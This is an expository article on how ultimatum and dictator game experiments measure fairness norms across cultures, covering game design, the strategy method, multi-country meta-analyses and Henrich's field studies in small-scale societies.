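# Cross-cultural variation in fairness norms measured by ultimatum and dictator games

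## The two games and what they measure

In both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, an experimenter provides a sum of money (the stake) for two people and lets one of them decide how to split it. In the ultimatum game, the other person can reject the split, and then neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the other person must accept it.

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) traces the first ultimatum experiment to 1,000 German marks of research money that Werner Güth obtained after a workshop in 1977. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the results. Researchers have since run ultimatum and dictator games with students, townspeople, farmers, herders and foragers in many countries, and both the offers and the refusals in the ultimatum game vary widely from place to place.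 A common interpretation is that the games measure fairness norms, which are shared rules about how to divide something that people follow partly because they expect others to follow and enforce them. If so, the variation is evidence against any claim that humanity has a single such rule, including the recent claim that AI models trained on human data inherit one. But people can make the same offer for reasons other than a norm, and the rules of each game determine which of those reasons a researcher can rule out.

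### Ten coins

Suppose the stake is ten coins. One player, the proposer, offers four of them, or 40% of the stake, to the other player, the responder. The responder accepts and gets four coins, and the proposer keeps six.

If the proposer offers two coins and the responder refuses, both leave with nothing. The refusal costs the responder two coins and the proposer eight. The veto has force because rejecting a low offer costs the responder little and the proposer a lot.

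In the dictator game, the first player might give the recipient three coins and keep seven. The game then ends, and the recipient cannot reject or change the split.

### What players who care only about money would do

If players want only money, economic theory predicts that the proposer will offer the smallest possible positive amount and the responder will accept it. This follows from working backwards from the last decision. A responder offered one coin out of ten chooses between one coin and none, so they accept it, and they would accept any larger offer for the same reason. A proposer who knows this offers one coin and keeps nine. The theory doesn't predict whether a responder would accept an offer of zero, since they get nothing either way. A dictator who wants only money keeps all ten coins, because the recipient can't reject the division.

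The argument assumes that proposers want as much money as they can expect to get and that they expect responders to accept any positive offer. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) states both assumptions explicitly. If the second is false, a proposer may make a large offer purely out of self-interest.

The prediction also depends on working backward from the responder's decision. A pair of plans is an equilibrium when neither player could gain by changing plans alone, and Güth and Kocher show that every split of the ten coins meets this looser test. For example, a responder might plan to refuse anything under four coins while the proposer offers exactly four. A proposer who cut the offer to three would get nothing, and the responder could not get more than four by changing plans. Backward reasoning rules out this pair because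 the threat is empty. If the offer were three coins, a responder who cared only about money would accept it. For this reason, Güth and Kocher think the common offer of half is less of a problem for game theory than the frequent refusal of low offers. A responder who refuses two coins gives up money for certain in the last move of the game, so no belief about the proposer can make the refusal profitable.

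### How researchers collect the answers

In the simplest procedure, the responder hears the actual offer and answers it. Brandts and Charness (2011) call this direct response in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*. If most proposers offer four or five coins, researchers learn almost nothing about how people would treat an offer of one. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) write in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* that the first ultimatum experiment had this problem because most of its offers were obviously fair.

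One version of the ultimatum game used what researchers now call the strategy method, in which the responder says in advance, for every possible offer, whether they would accept it. Students at the University of British Columbia marked each split on a list of ways to divide $10, in steps of 50 cents, as acceptable or unacceptable. Their answer for the split their partner had actually chosen decided the outcome.

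With ten coins, a responder might mark offers of zero, one and two as unacceptable and offers of three or more as acceptable. Three coins is this person's minimum acceptable offer, or rejection threshold. Some researchers skip the list and ask for that number directly. This assumes that anyone who accepts three coins also accepts any larger offer. Güth and Kocher report that most responders fit this pattern, but a small number refuse offers above half. A question about the lowest acceptable amount cannot detect these responders, and the Canadian list could not either, because it stopped at the even split.

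In the three groups of Canadian students, the average minimum acceptable offer ranged from $2.00 to $2.59, while the average offer ranged from $4.21 to $4.76. The gap of about two dollars could equally reflect generosity or caution, since a proposer who doesn't know the partner's minimum has reason to offer well above the average minimum.

Researchers have not settled whether people respond to a list of possible offers as they would to a real offer. Of the 29 comparisons Brandts and Charness found across many kinds of game, 16 showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine gave mixed results. In one ultimatum experiment, slightly more than 10% of responders accepted three units out of ten when they received that offer, while 50% accepted it on a list. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found a difference in the opposite direction.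 In their laboratory game over one euro, responders were 18 percentage points more likely to accept when answering a real offer, after controlling for offer size. Asking for a threshold gave much the same results as asking for the full list. They argue that the two procedures are equivalent only in money terms, because a person's answer to one possible offer can affect how that person feels about the others. For example, someone might enjoy declaring that they would refuse an insulting offer, without losing money if that offer never comes. Because the direction of the bias is in doubt, comparing refusal rates between two populations is much safer when both answered in the same way.

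In most versions, players interact only once and never learn who their partner is. Playing once removes an obvious selfish motive for refusing a low offer, which is to teach the other player to offer more next time. Anonymity is meant to keep family ties, old debts and rank out of the decision. Henrich (2010) argues in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* that players without such cues fall back on local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. This interpretation depends on players believing that they are anonymous, which they may not. Players are also typically hidden only from each other and not from the experimenters, as Henrich, Boyd and colleagues note in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*.

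The stake is usually real money, and its worth depends on where the game takes place. Henrich set it at one day's local wage in each of 15 populations, so that an offer of 40% meant the same share of a day's pay everywhere. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) could replicate their ultimatum results only when they paid the players. The amount seems to matter much less than whether players are paid. According to Henrich and colleagues, even stakes worth three months' income leave the basic ultimatum results largely unchanged.

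### Four reasons to offer four coins

A proposer who offers four coins out of ten may dislike unequal outcomes and be willing to pay to avoid them, whatever anyone else does or expects. Formal models of inequality aversion describe this motive.

A quite different proposer would gladly keep all ten coins but believes that responders will refuse a low offer. Say this person thinks that everyone would accept five coins, nine people in ten would accept four, six in ten would accept three and three in ten would accept two. An offer of five then earns five coins for certain. An offer of four earns six coins nine times in ten, or 5.4 on average. Three coins earns 4.2 on average and two coins only 2.4. Four is the best bet, and generosity has nothing to do with it. (If the beliefs are accurate, it is also the income-maximizing offer, the one that really would earn proposers the most.)

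A proposer may also be following a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, one account of norms requires a conditional preference for conforming and a belief that other people will conform. On this account, someone who gives four coins to follow a norm would stop on learning that everyone else gives one, whereas someone who simply prefers equality would not. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found such conditional behaviour. When they told responders the average offer before the responders decided, both the offers and the likelihood of rejection rose. An offer of three coins leaves the same gap between the two players whether the average is three or five, so a dislike of that gap alone would not predict the change. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike departures from a norm of equity.

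Finally, the proposer may want to look good. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, tested this with a $20 dictator game in which everyone in the room would learn how much each dictator ended up giving and to whom. In some versions chance could override the dictator and set the gift at $1 or $19, and the onlookers could not tell whether chance or the dictator had chosen. When chance never intervened, 69% of the 29 dictators gave half and 3% gave $1. When chance intervened three times in four, 34% of the dictators' own choices were equal splits and 48% were gifts of $1. The only difference for a dictator free to choose was that onlookers might attribute a $1 gift to chance. Because the experiment deliberately made gifts public, it is better evidence that the motive exists than of how strong it is among anonymous players.

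Researchers cannot tell from an ultimatum offer alone which of these four reasons lie behind it. Henrich treats the offer as a measure of social motives combined with the proposer's assessment of how likely a rejection is. The responder's decision is easier to interpret, since a refusal shows a willingness to pay to block a split, but it does not show why. Kahneman and colleagues could not say whether their students were reluctant to take part in an unfair deal or wanted to punish the person who proposed it.

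Recipients in the dictator game cannot refuse, so a gift must have some motive other than fear of refusal. In an early version, Kahneman and colleagues had 161 students at Cornell University choose between keeping $18 of $20 and splitting the money equally, and 76% split it. They took this as stronger evidence of fairness towards strangers than their ultimatum results. It is stronger evidence, but the students had only two options, so one who wanted to give $6 had to give $2 or $10. When dictators can give any amount, typically only 20 to 30% of them give half, according to Andreoni and Bernheim. A gift also doesn't show which of the remaining motives produced it. Bolton, Katok and Zwick, in *Dictator game giving*, contrast rules of fairness with acts of kindness, and either could explain the same gift.

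Researchers can learn more by running both games. Forsythe and colleagues found that the results of the two differ significantly when the money is real, and inferred that fairness by itself cannot explain what people do in them. If a group offers four coins in the ultimatum game and gives two in the dictator game, fear of rejection may not account for the whole difference. Güth and Kocher point out that the usual dictator game removes both the recipient's veto and any way for the recipient to object. They would rather compare the ultimatum game with a version in which the recipient can refuse the gift and the dictator hears about the refusal but keeps the rest regardless.

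Researchers can also ask about beliefs directly. Bellemare and colleagues asked proposers in a representative Dutch sample how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. The average answers were far from the actual acceptance rates. A researcher who assumes proposers know the true rates may therefore mistake a wrong belief for a generous motive, or the reverse.

Identical results in the ultimatum game can come from different motives. Consider a hypothetical upland village and lakeside village where every proposer offers four coins and every responder accepts. The upland proposers would like to keep everything, but they believe that people refuse anything under four. The lakeside proposers know that nobody would refuse even a single coin, but they dislike leaving a partner with much less than they have themselves. A dictator game would reveal the difference, because upland gifts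 would drop to nothing while lakeside gifts stayed at four. The strategy method would also show whether upland responders would really refuse less than four coins. They may not, but a false belief that they would can keep offers at four indefinitely, because nobody tests it by offering less. Similarly, proposers in two villages with identical preferences will make different offers if they expect different refusals.

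People in a hypothetical market town also give four coins in both games and accept any offer, but they give four because people in the town do so and expect it of one another. Both games would produce the same results there as in the lakeside village. To distinguish the two places, an experimenter would have to change what the players know about each other, for instance by truthfully telling dictators that most people in an earlier session gave one coin. Gifts should then fall in the town but stay the same in the village.

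## Offers and rejections in industrial countries

Students in two cities may make different offers because of the translation, the exchange rate or the experimenter's manner, rather than a difference in fairness norms. In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) tried to rule out these causes by running two experiments in each city.

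### Four cities

Roth and colleagues ran an ultimatum game and a market experiment in four countries. In the market, several buyers bid for an item from a single seller. A buyer who bids low loses to someone who bids slightly more, so theory predicts that bids will climb until the seller gets nearly everything. This happened in all four countries, with no differences between them that affected players' earnings. The ultimatum game results differed from the theoretical prediction in every country, and they also differed between countries. Language, currency and experimenter varied between cities in both experiments, but only bargaining differed, so the researchers concluded that these factors did not cause the differences in bargaining.

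The market game is a good control for students who misunderstood the instructions or thought the money too little to bother with. It is less effective at detecting subtler problems. Buyers have to outbid their rivals whether they are generous or greedy, so a translation that made "offer" sound a little like "gift" could raise ultimatum offers in one city without changing offers in the market game.

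Offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan, and lowest in Israel. In the last round, the most common offer was still 50% in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 40% in Jerusalem. Responders in every country rejected a substantial number of offers.

Responders did not reject low offers more often in the places where low offers were common. This suggests that students in Jerusalem were not simply tougher bargainers. Tougher bargainers would offer less as proposers but also demand more as responders, so bargaining would break down more often. Proposers and responders in each city seem to have roughly agreed on what was acceptable, but the acceptable amount differed between cities. A local fairness norm would produce this pattern. So would proposers who cared only about money and had learned, over several rounds with new partners, how little the responders in their city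 would accept. In that case, the cities would differ in what responders accepted, and proposers would adjust their offers to match.

In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner later fitted the same data with a model in which players care about their own money, the other player's money and the uncertainty of the outcome. They estimated that responders in all four countries put a negative weight on the proposer's earnings. For example, if each coin the proposer gets bothers a responder as much as losing 0.3 of a coin, an offer of two coins out of ten leaves the proposer with eight and is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 to the responder, who refuses it. An offer of three is worth 3 − 2.1 = 0.9, so the responder accepts. This calculation doesn't involve any idea of a fair share, so the refusals in the four cities are consistent with fairness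 norms but can be explained without them.

### Pooling the ultimatum experiments

Roth and colleagues visited only one city per country. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, object that the gap between Pittsburgh and Jerusalem might be no larger than the gap between Pittsburgh and New York. They also note that Roth's team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, while a later comparison of students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo found the reverse. A third study found no difference between Vienna and Kyoto.

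A meta-analysis pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, including only standard ultimatum games with real money and anonymous partners. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Across experiments, average offers ranged from 26% to 58% and refusal rates from zero to 40%.

These are the simple averages for the industrial countries with at least two results:

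| Place | Results | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern United States | 22 | 40.5% | 17.2% |
| Western United States | 6 | 42.6% | 9.4% |
| Israel | 5 | 41.7% | 17.7% |
| France | 3 | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Japan | 3 | 44.7% | 19.3% |
| Slovakia | 3 | 43.2% | 12.7% |
| Netherlands | 2 | 42.3% | 9.2% |
| Romania | 2 | 37.0% | 23.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 34.3% | 23.4% |

The ranking in this table differs from the one in the four-city study. Israeli offers are slightly higher than those in the eastern United States, and Japanese offers are higher than both. However, most rows are based on very few experiments, which differ in ways that affect the results.

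Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated several of these effects. Players offered about three percentage points more in their first or only game. Larger stakes lowered the share offered, but by less than six points between the smallest stake and the largest. Responders refused about 13 points more often under the strategy method, which in these studies always meant naming a single threshold. That effect is almost as large as the average refusal rate and could easily be mistaken for a difference between countries. Economics and business students, who made up most of the samples, showed no detectable difference in behavior from other players.

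After adjusting for such things, Oosterbeek and colleagues compared eight regions and found no significant differences among proposers. The refusal rate for responders in the western United States was seven percentage points lower than in the eastern United States, while the rate for Asian responders was 13 points higher. The evidence for the Asian difference is weaker, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Asia is also an odd grouping here because it combines Indonesia and Japan with Mongolia, where responders refused 5% of offers, and Papua New Guinea, where they refused 34%.

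The American result is relevant to the complaint about single cities. The estimated gap between the western and eastern United States is larger than the gap between the eastern United States and any other region except Asia. If California and Pennsylvania were in different countries, a researcher who compared one university from each might well have reported a cultural difference.

Proposers may differ between regions. The estimate for Africa is about four points above that for the eastern United States, and a gap of eight points is within the margin of error. Grouping countries by continent can also hide differences between neighbouring countries.

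Oosterbeek and colleagues then tested whether national traits could explain the results. Scores for individualism, acceptance of unequal power, trust and approval of competition did not help explain them, and neither did national income or income inequality. Proposers did offer less in countries that scored higher on respect for authority, but this finding deserves little weight. Testing seven traits against two outcomes makes 14 tests, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about half the time. Also, the country with the highest authority score is Peru, whose only result is a 26% average offer among the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Amazon whose attitudes a national survey may not reflect.

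### Pooling the dictator experiments

Dictator gifts vary more than ultimatum offers. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave about 28% on average, while more than a third gave nothing. Gifts were smaller in more developed countries. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked the analysis and confirmed most of it, but they found that dictators gave less when they could also take money from the recipient, whereas Engel had found no significant effect. Keeping everything is the meanest choice in the standard game but not when taking is allowed, so some people may give in the standard game to avoid making the meanest choice available.

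A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, combined 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results from experiments with neutral wording, at least eight possible offers and at least $4 to divide. The average ultimatum offer was 41.5% and the average dictator gift was 25.3%. Dictator gifts varied more with economic development, measured by an index of income, poverty and human development. The predicted average gift is 36% in the least developed country in the data and 21% in the most developed, while the predicted ultimatum offer falls only from 42% to 38%.

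Research methods also change along this scale. Researchers in rich countries mostly work in university laboratories, nearly always with students, while those in poor countries more often work in the field. Dictators in laboratories gave about six points less than those outside them. Adjusting for this difference cuts the estimated effect of development on gifts by almost half on that index, though the effect remains significant. After the same adjustment, the effect on ultimatum offers is no longer significant. Comparing Swiss students with Kenyan villagers, for example, therefore mixes a difference between countries with a difference between students and other people.

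### Onlookers in 60 countries

The obvious remedy is to give ordinary adults in every country the same task. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to do this, covering more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. It used nationally representative samples from the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. Participants divided money between two other people as onlookers, rather than playing the ultimatum or dictator game.

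Those two people were real workers on an online labour platform. The researchers randomly varied whether a bonus went to the better performer or to the winner of a lottery. The onlooker could leave the division alone or move money from one worker to the other. The researchers also randomly varied whether moving money reduced the total.

An onlooker who divides money between two workers keeps none of it, and neither worker can veto the division. Greed and fear of rejection therefore don't affect the choice, which makes it a cleaner measure of what people consider fair than either the ultimatum or the dictator game. But the task doesn't measure how much people would pay for fairness. Someone who splits a stranger's lottery winnings equally may still keep all the money as a dictator.

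Across the world, people accepted inequality more readily when it came from performance than when it came from luck, and this distinction mattered much more to them than the cost of redistribution. People in different countries disagreed mainly about luck. Meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck, were most common in Western countries. Many countries also had substantial numbers of libertarians, who accept both, and egalitarians, who accept neither. *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release for the study's journal publication in September 2026, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains made by chance.

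In the standard ultimatum and dictator games, chance also decides who divides the money, so a low offer may come from someone who thinks a windfall belongs to whoever receives it. A recipient who shares that view may not feel cheated. The onlooker task shows that people in different countries disagree about what is fair even when they have nothing to gain from the answer, but it cannot establish whether views about windfalls affect behavior in the two games.

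### What students can and cannot show

Students are cheap to recruit and useful to compare across countries. Students in Tokyo and Pittsburgh are of similar age, can read the same instructions and are used to tests, so a difference between them is less likely to come from age or schooling than a difference between a student and a herder. Student samples are also enough to refute the claim that people everywhere care only about money, because that claim would have to hold for students too.

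Student samples are a poor guide to the size of national differences, partly because the link between education and views on inequality varies by country. In an earlier onlooker experiment, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. Barr and Miller (2019), in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, point out that highly educated Americans in that study accepted significantly more inequality than less educated Americans, but only when the inequality had a particular cause. In Norway the difference ran the other way, though it was not significant. Recruiting only university students in the two countries could therefore exaggerate the gap between Americans and Norwegians in general.

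Some students are also unusual within their own country. In *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026) gave American MBA students an onlooker task. The students left more inequality between workers than the average American did. They also reacted strongly when redistribution wasted money, whereas representative American samples barely react. Future managers are an extreme case, and ordinary undergraduates may be closer to the public, but finding out how close requires testing the public as well.

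For a long time researchers had little data except from students, and those results were very consistent. According to Henrich and colleagues, the most common ultimatum offer is typically half, the average is 40 to 45%, and responders reject an offer of 20% about half the time. A proposer who offers two coins out of ten therefore earns four on average, less than the five from an accepted equal split. In the dictator game the most common gift is nothing, and the average is usually between 20 and 30%.

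Hundreds of experiments in dozens of countries produced similar results. Practice, age and sex had little effect on them. Because people with different languages, religions and governments all offered a little under half, it was natural to infer that a universal human trait was responsible.

The four-city study found differences, but its results could still be read as evidence of a shared human nature. Offers of 40% in Jerusalem and 50% in Pittsburgh look similar when compared with a prediction of almost nothing. However, the students in these cities have all spent years in school and live in societies where people buy most of what they need from strangers. An experiment confined to them cannot separate the effects of that life from human nature. Adding university students from another country does not help much, because they live in much the same way. Henrich and colleagues therefore took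 the games to foragers, herders and small farmers.

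## Field experiments in small-scale societies

The first of these games took place in Camisea, a village of 260 people in the Peruvian Amazon. Joseph Henrich, then a graduate student in Los Angeles, was studying economic decisions among the Machiguenga, who hunt, fish, gather and grow manioc in forest clearings. Machiguenga families produce most of what they need, rarely work with other families and almost never trade with strangers. Even so, Henrich and his teacher Robert Boyd expected them to play the ultimatum game much as other people do, as Ensminger and Henrich recall in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*.

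### Camisea and Los Angeles

Henrich's experiment in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* used a stake of 20 soles, or about 2.3 days' pay at the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired local people. Henrich explained the game in Spanish to 12 young men who had volunteered, and a bilingual schoolteacher explained it again in Machiguenga. Each player then heard it a third time in private and had to answer at least two practice questions correctly. The other 30 players came from a random draw. Several people who still could not answer the questions after half an hour did not play.

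The 21 proposers offered 26% on average. The most common offer was 15%, and nearly three-quarters offered either 15% or 25%. Responders received ten offers below 20% and refused one of them, the only refusal in the experiment. A proposer who offered 15% and faced a one-in-ten chance of refusal could therefore expect to earn 76.5% of the stake, compared with 50% from an equal split.

When Henrich asked responders why they accepted so little, many found it hard to explain. Several said that they would always take any money, however much the proposer kept. They seemed to feel unlucky that they had been responders, rather than feeling cheated by the proposer. The few proposers who offered half called an equal split fair, but they were also sure that other people in the village would accept less, so fear of refusal does not explain their offers. All of these proposers had had more contact with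 Westerners than their neighbors had, especially with North American missionaries, and Henrich suspects that they learned the idea of an equal split through that contact.

Henrich worried that something in his procedure had caused the low offers, so he ran nearly the same experiment with anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The department had about 70 members, roughly the number of adults in Camisea. He used the same script and practice questions and raised the stake to $160 to match 2.3 days of a student's pay. The 15 proposers offered 48% on average, and no responder refused. According to Ensminger and Henrich, all but one proposer offered exactly half.

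Some Los Angeles proposers said they wanted to be fair. Others thought most people would accept less than half but wanted to be certain of their $80. Responders said they would refuse offers below about 25%, and a few said they would refuse anything below half.

With samples this small, chance could easily produce a gap of six or seven percentage points between the two places, but not a gap of 22. The control experiment also makes the size of the stake, the instructions and Henrich's manner unlikely explanations. It could not control for how each group saw Henrich, but he points out that the Machiguenga had reason to look generous in front of a rich visitor with useful things to give away, which should have raised their offers. The comparison of responders is weaker because nobody in Los Angeles received an offer below 20%, so the students only said what they would refuse, while the Machiguenga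 had real money in front of them.

Henrich returned the next summer with Natalie Smith to run a different game. Players could take money out of a common fund, and the experimenters increased whatever was left and shared it equally among the players. Henrich and colleagues report that the Machiguenga left an average of 22% of what they could have taken, while students at the University of Michigan left 43% under the same instructions. This makes it less likely that the low offers in the ultimatum game came from a peculiarity of that game.

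### Fifteen societies

The Machiguenga might still have been an exception. Funded by the MacArthur Foundation, 12 experienced field researchers ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, meaning populations that live in small communities, mainly by foraging, gardening, herding or small farming. Henrich and colleagues chose some groups that resembled the Machiguenga, to see whether the result would recur, and others that lived very differently. The game was played once and anonymously by 564 pairs, for stakes of at least a day's wage.

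These are the published results for nine of the groups:

| Group | Country and livelihood | Pairs | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua | Ecuador, forest gardening | 15 | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga | Peru, forest gardening | 21 | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza | Tanzania, foraging | 55 | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Mapuche | Chile, small farming | 31 | 34% | 50% | 2 of 31 |
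| Tsimane | Bolivia, forest gardening | 70 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma | Kenya, herding | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché | Paraguay, gardening and foraging | 51 | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera | Indonesia, foraging and trade | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |

The refusals in Lamalera are not comparable with those in the other societies, because Michael Alvard, who ran the game there, showed responders fake offers averaging 30% instead of the real ones, which were much higher. He also used packs of cigarettes instead of money so that the game would not look like gambling.

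Average offers in the 15 societies ranged from 25% of the stake among the Quichua to 57%, extending below and above the usual student results. No society's proposers commonly made the minimal offer that theory predicts for purely selfish players.

The same theory did much better with responders. Henrich and colleagues conclude that it correctly predicts what they did in about half of the societies, although it generally fails with students. But some of these results are weak evidence for the theory, because the responders received few low offers. Aché responders, for example, accepted all 51 offers, but only two of those were for 20% of the stake or less. People offered nearly half the stake have little reason to refuse, whatever they think about fairness.

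The Ecuadorian experiment allows an unusually direct comparison of proposers. John Patton randomly paired players from a mixed pool of Quichua and Achuar, two peoples of the Ecuadorian forest. Quichua proposers offered 25% on average, and Achuar proposers offered 43%. Because their partners came from the same pool, both groups faced the same actual risk that a given offer would be refused, so differences in responders' behavior cannot explain the gap. The two groups may still have held different beliefs about that risk, and the samples were small, with 15 proposers in one group and 14 in the other.

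Average offers also don't show how much people within a society agree with each other. In *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, Henrich and Smith (2004) found that Mapuche offers ranged from 5% to 65%, with peaks at 15%, 33% and 50%. The standard deviation was 18 percentage points among the Mapuche and 6.5 among students in Los Angeles. Henrich and Smith suggest that Americans agree more closely about the proper offer. Offers should cluster if everyone in a community follows the same rule for dividing money, so the wide scatter suggests that the Mapuche had no single rule for this game, or that different players applied different rules.

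Mapuche offers were also very close to those in Jerusalem, where students in the four-city study offered 36% in their first round. But Mapuche responders refused two of 12 low offers, while the Jerusalem students refused five of seven. Small-scale societies therefore do not all fall at one end of a scale with students at the other.

### Low offers accepted and low offers refused

The Tsimane and the Hadza show most clearly that groups with similar average offers can respond differently to low ones. Their average offers were only four percentage points apart. Almost half of the Tsimane offers were 30% of the stake or less, and Tsimane responders accepted every one. Hadza responders rejected 13 of 55 offers, including nine of the 21 that were 20% or less.

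The Hadza offered slightly less than the Tsimane, though they should have offered more if proposers offered whatever it took to avoid refusal. Hadza proposers and responders, unlike those in the four-city study, may have disagreed about what was acceptable. Hadza proposers may also have been taking a sensible gamble. Henrich and colleagues estimate that the average Hadza offer was close to the income-maximizing one, since a proposer who offers little keeps a lot whenever the responder accepts.

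The evidence about very low offers is thinner than these totals suggest. Only five of the 70 Tsimane offers were for 20% or less. If 45% of Tsimane responders would have refused such an offer, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that all five would be accepted. One Machiguenga refusal in ten low offers is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 40%. Pooling the groups makes the contrast with the Hadza more convincing. Tsimane, Machiguenga and Quichua responders together refused one of 18 offers of 20% or less, while Hadza responders refused nine of 21. Among other groups, Au responders received only one offer that low and Orma responders received none.

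### A second project with stricter rules

Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009), in *Homo Æqualis*, explain that researchers returned to the field both because refusals had been rare and because procedures had differed from place to place. The organizers of the first project had given field researchers guidelines instead of a fixed script because nobody knew what would work in remote villages. Ensminger and Henrich now call this a mistake, though probably a necessary one.

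The second project, with most of its fieldwork in 2003 and 2004, used the strategy method with 11 possible offers, from nothing to the whole stake in steps of 10%. In a pilot in rural Missouri, some responders seemed to think that their refusals would push the proposer to offer more, as if they were haggling. According to Henrich, after the pilot the researchers wrote the proposer's offer on a piece of paper and laid it face down in view of the responder, to make clear that the offer could no longer change.

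The researchers drew adults at random from each community, and nearly everyone they invited came. The stake was about a day's local wage everywhere, and they paid it in ten coins or notes so that players could see and handle each possible split. Everyone received a further fifth of a day's wage for turning up. Independent translators turned each local script back into English to check that its meaning had not changed.

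Gossip could also distort the results. In separate experiments between the two projects, team members worked in large villages where young activists told everybody to offer half in the ultimatum game. Nearly everyone obeyed, and the researchers stopped the games and discarded the data. In the second project, monitors therefore prevented waiting players from discussing the game, and people who played on the second day heard about it only the evening before or that morning. When everyone in a village offers half, they may be following a long-standing norm or recent instructions.

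The second project added the dictator game, which players usually played just before the ultimatum game, keeping the same role but changing partners. Other sessions used the third-party punishment game, in which an onlooker can pay to have a dictator fined. Suppose the dictator keeps nine of ten coins and gives one away. The onlooker starts with five coins and can spend one to take three from the dictator, which leaves the dictator with six, the recipient with one and the onlooker with four. An onlooker who cares only about money never does this. Onlookers also answered by the strategy method.

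According to Henrich, 2,148 people in 15 populations took part. Ten of the populations were new. Not all were small-scale societies, since they included workers in Accra, the capital of Ghana, and adults in rural Missouri.

Average ultimatum offers ranged from 25% among the Maragoli, farmers in Kenya, to 51% among the Sursurunga, gardeners in Papua New Guinea. This range is nearly as wide as in the first project, even though the procedure was much more uniform and most of the populations were different. Average dictator gifts ranged from 26% to 47%.

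The strategy method also revealed differences that actual refusals might never have shown. Barr and colleagues report the same average ultimatum offer, 40%, on Yasawa Island in Fiji and among the Gusii, another farming people in Kenya, but the average minimum acceptable offer was 6% on Yasawa and 38% among the Gusii. Most Yasawans would have accepted almost any offer, while nearly all Gusii responders would have refused one or two coins. Even the 6% figure overstates Yasawans' willingness to lose money over a bad offer, because anyone who refuses an offer of zero loses nothing. About 30% of Yasawans would have accepted an offer of zero.

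Gusii players also differed little from each other, with a standard deviation of five points for offers and six for minimum acceptable offers. (Barr and colleagues label these figures standard errors, but they are far too large for that.) One would expect this if the Gusii had a clear rule that everyone knew.

The Maragoli, who share ancestors with the Gusii, made an average ultimatum offer of 25%, below their average minimum acceptable offer of 30%. Ensminger and Henrich mention that the Maragoli were short of land and suffering a severe drought, while the Gusii were having a normal year. Hardship may well have lowered Maragoli offers, but it doesn't fully explain them, because Maragoli players gave 35% on average in the dictator game, where nobody could refuse. Neither hardship nor fear of refusal explains why they would offer less in the ultimatum game.

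The third-party game helps clarify what a refusal in the ultimatum game means. Hadza responders had an average minimum acceptable offer of 25%, so many would give up money rather than accept a low offer. As onlookers, however, they rarely paid to punish a dictator who gave someone else a low share. The lowest gift they would leave unpunished averaged 9%, compared with 41% among the Gusii. Punishment was less effective for both groups in this game than in the ultimatum game, but the Gusii still punished low gifts. Spending one coin took only three from the dictator, whereas refusing an offer of one coin cost the proposer nine.

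The Gusii results fit a fairness norm that people enforce even on behalf of others, while Hadza refusals look more like individuals defending their own share. A later experiment also fits this interpretation. *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, a Washington State University news release, reports that 59% of Hadza players who started with fewer tokens than a campmate took some of the campmate's tokens, often more than they needed to make the shares equal.

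### The same peoples twice

Researchers ran the ultimatum game with the Tsimane, the Hadza and the Au in both projects, which makes it possible to check how well the results replicate some years later with a different procedure.

| Group | Average offer, first project | Average offer, second project | Offers refused, first project | Average minimum acceptable offer, second project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
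| Tsimane | 37% (70 pairs) | 27% (36 proposers) | 0 of 70 | 7% |
| Hadza | 33% (55 pairs) | 26% (31 proposers) | 13 of 55 | 25% |
| Au | 43% (30 pairs) | 44% (30 proposers) | 8 of 30 | 20% |

Responders' behavior changed less between the two projects than the size of offers did. Tsimane responders accepted every offer in the first project, and in the second only one of 33 would have refused an offer of 10%. The Hadza were willing to refuse low offers both times. The Au were unusually willing in both projects to refuse offers above half as well as below it. The Tsimane result is more impressive because the second project used the strategy method, and responders in the pooled ultimatum experiments refused more often under that method.

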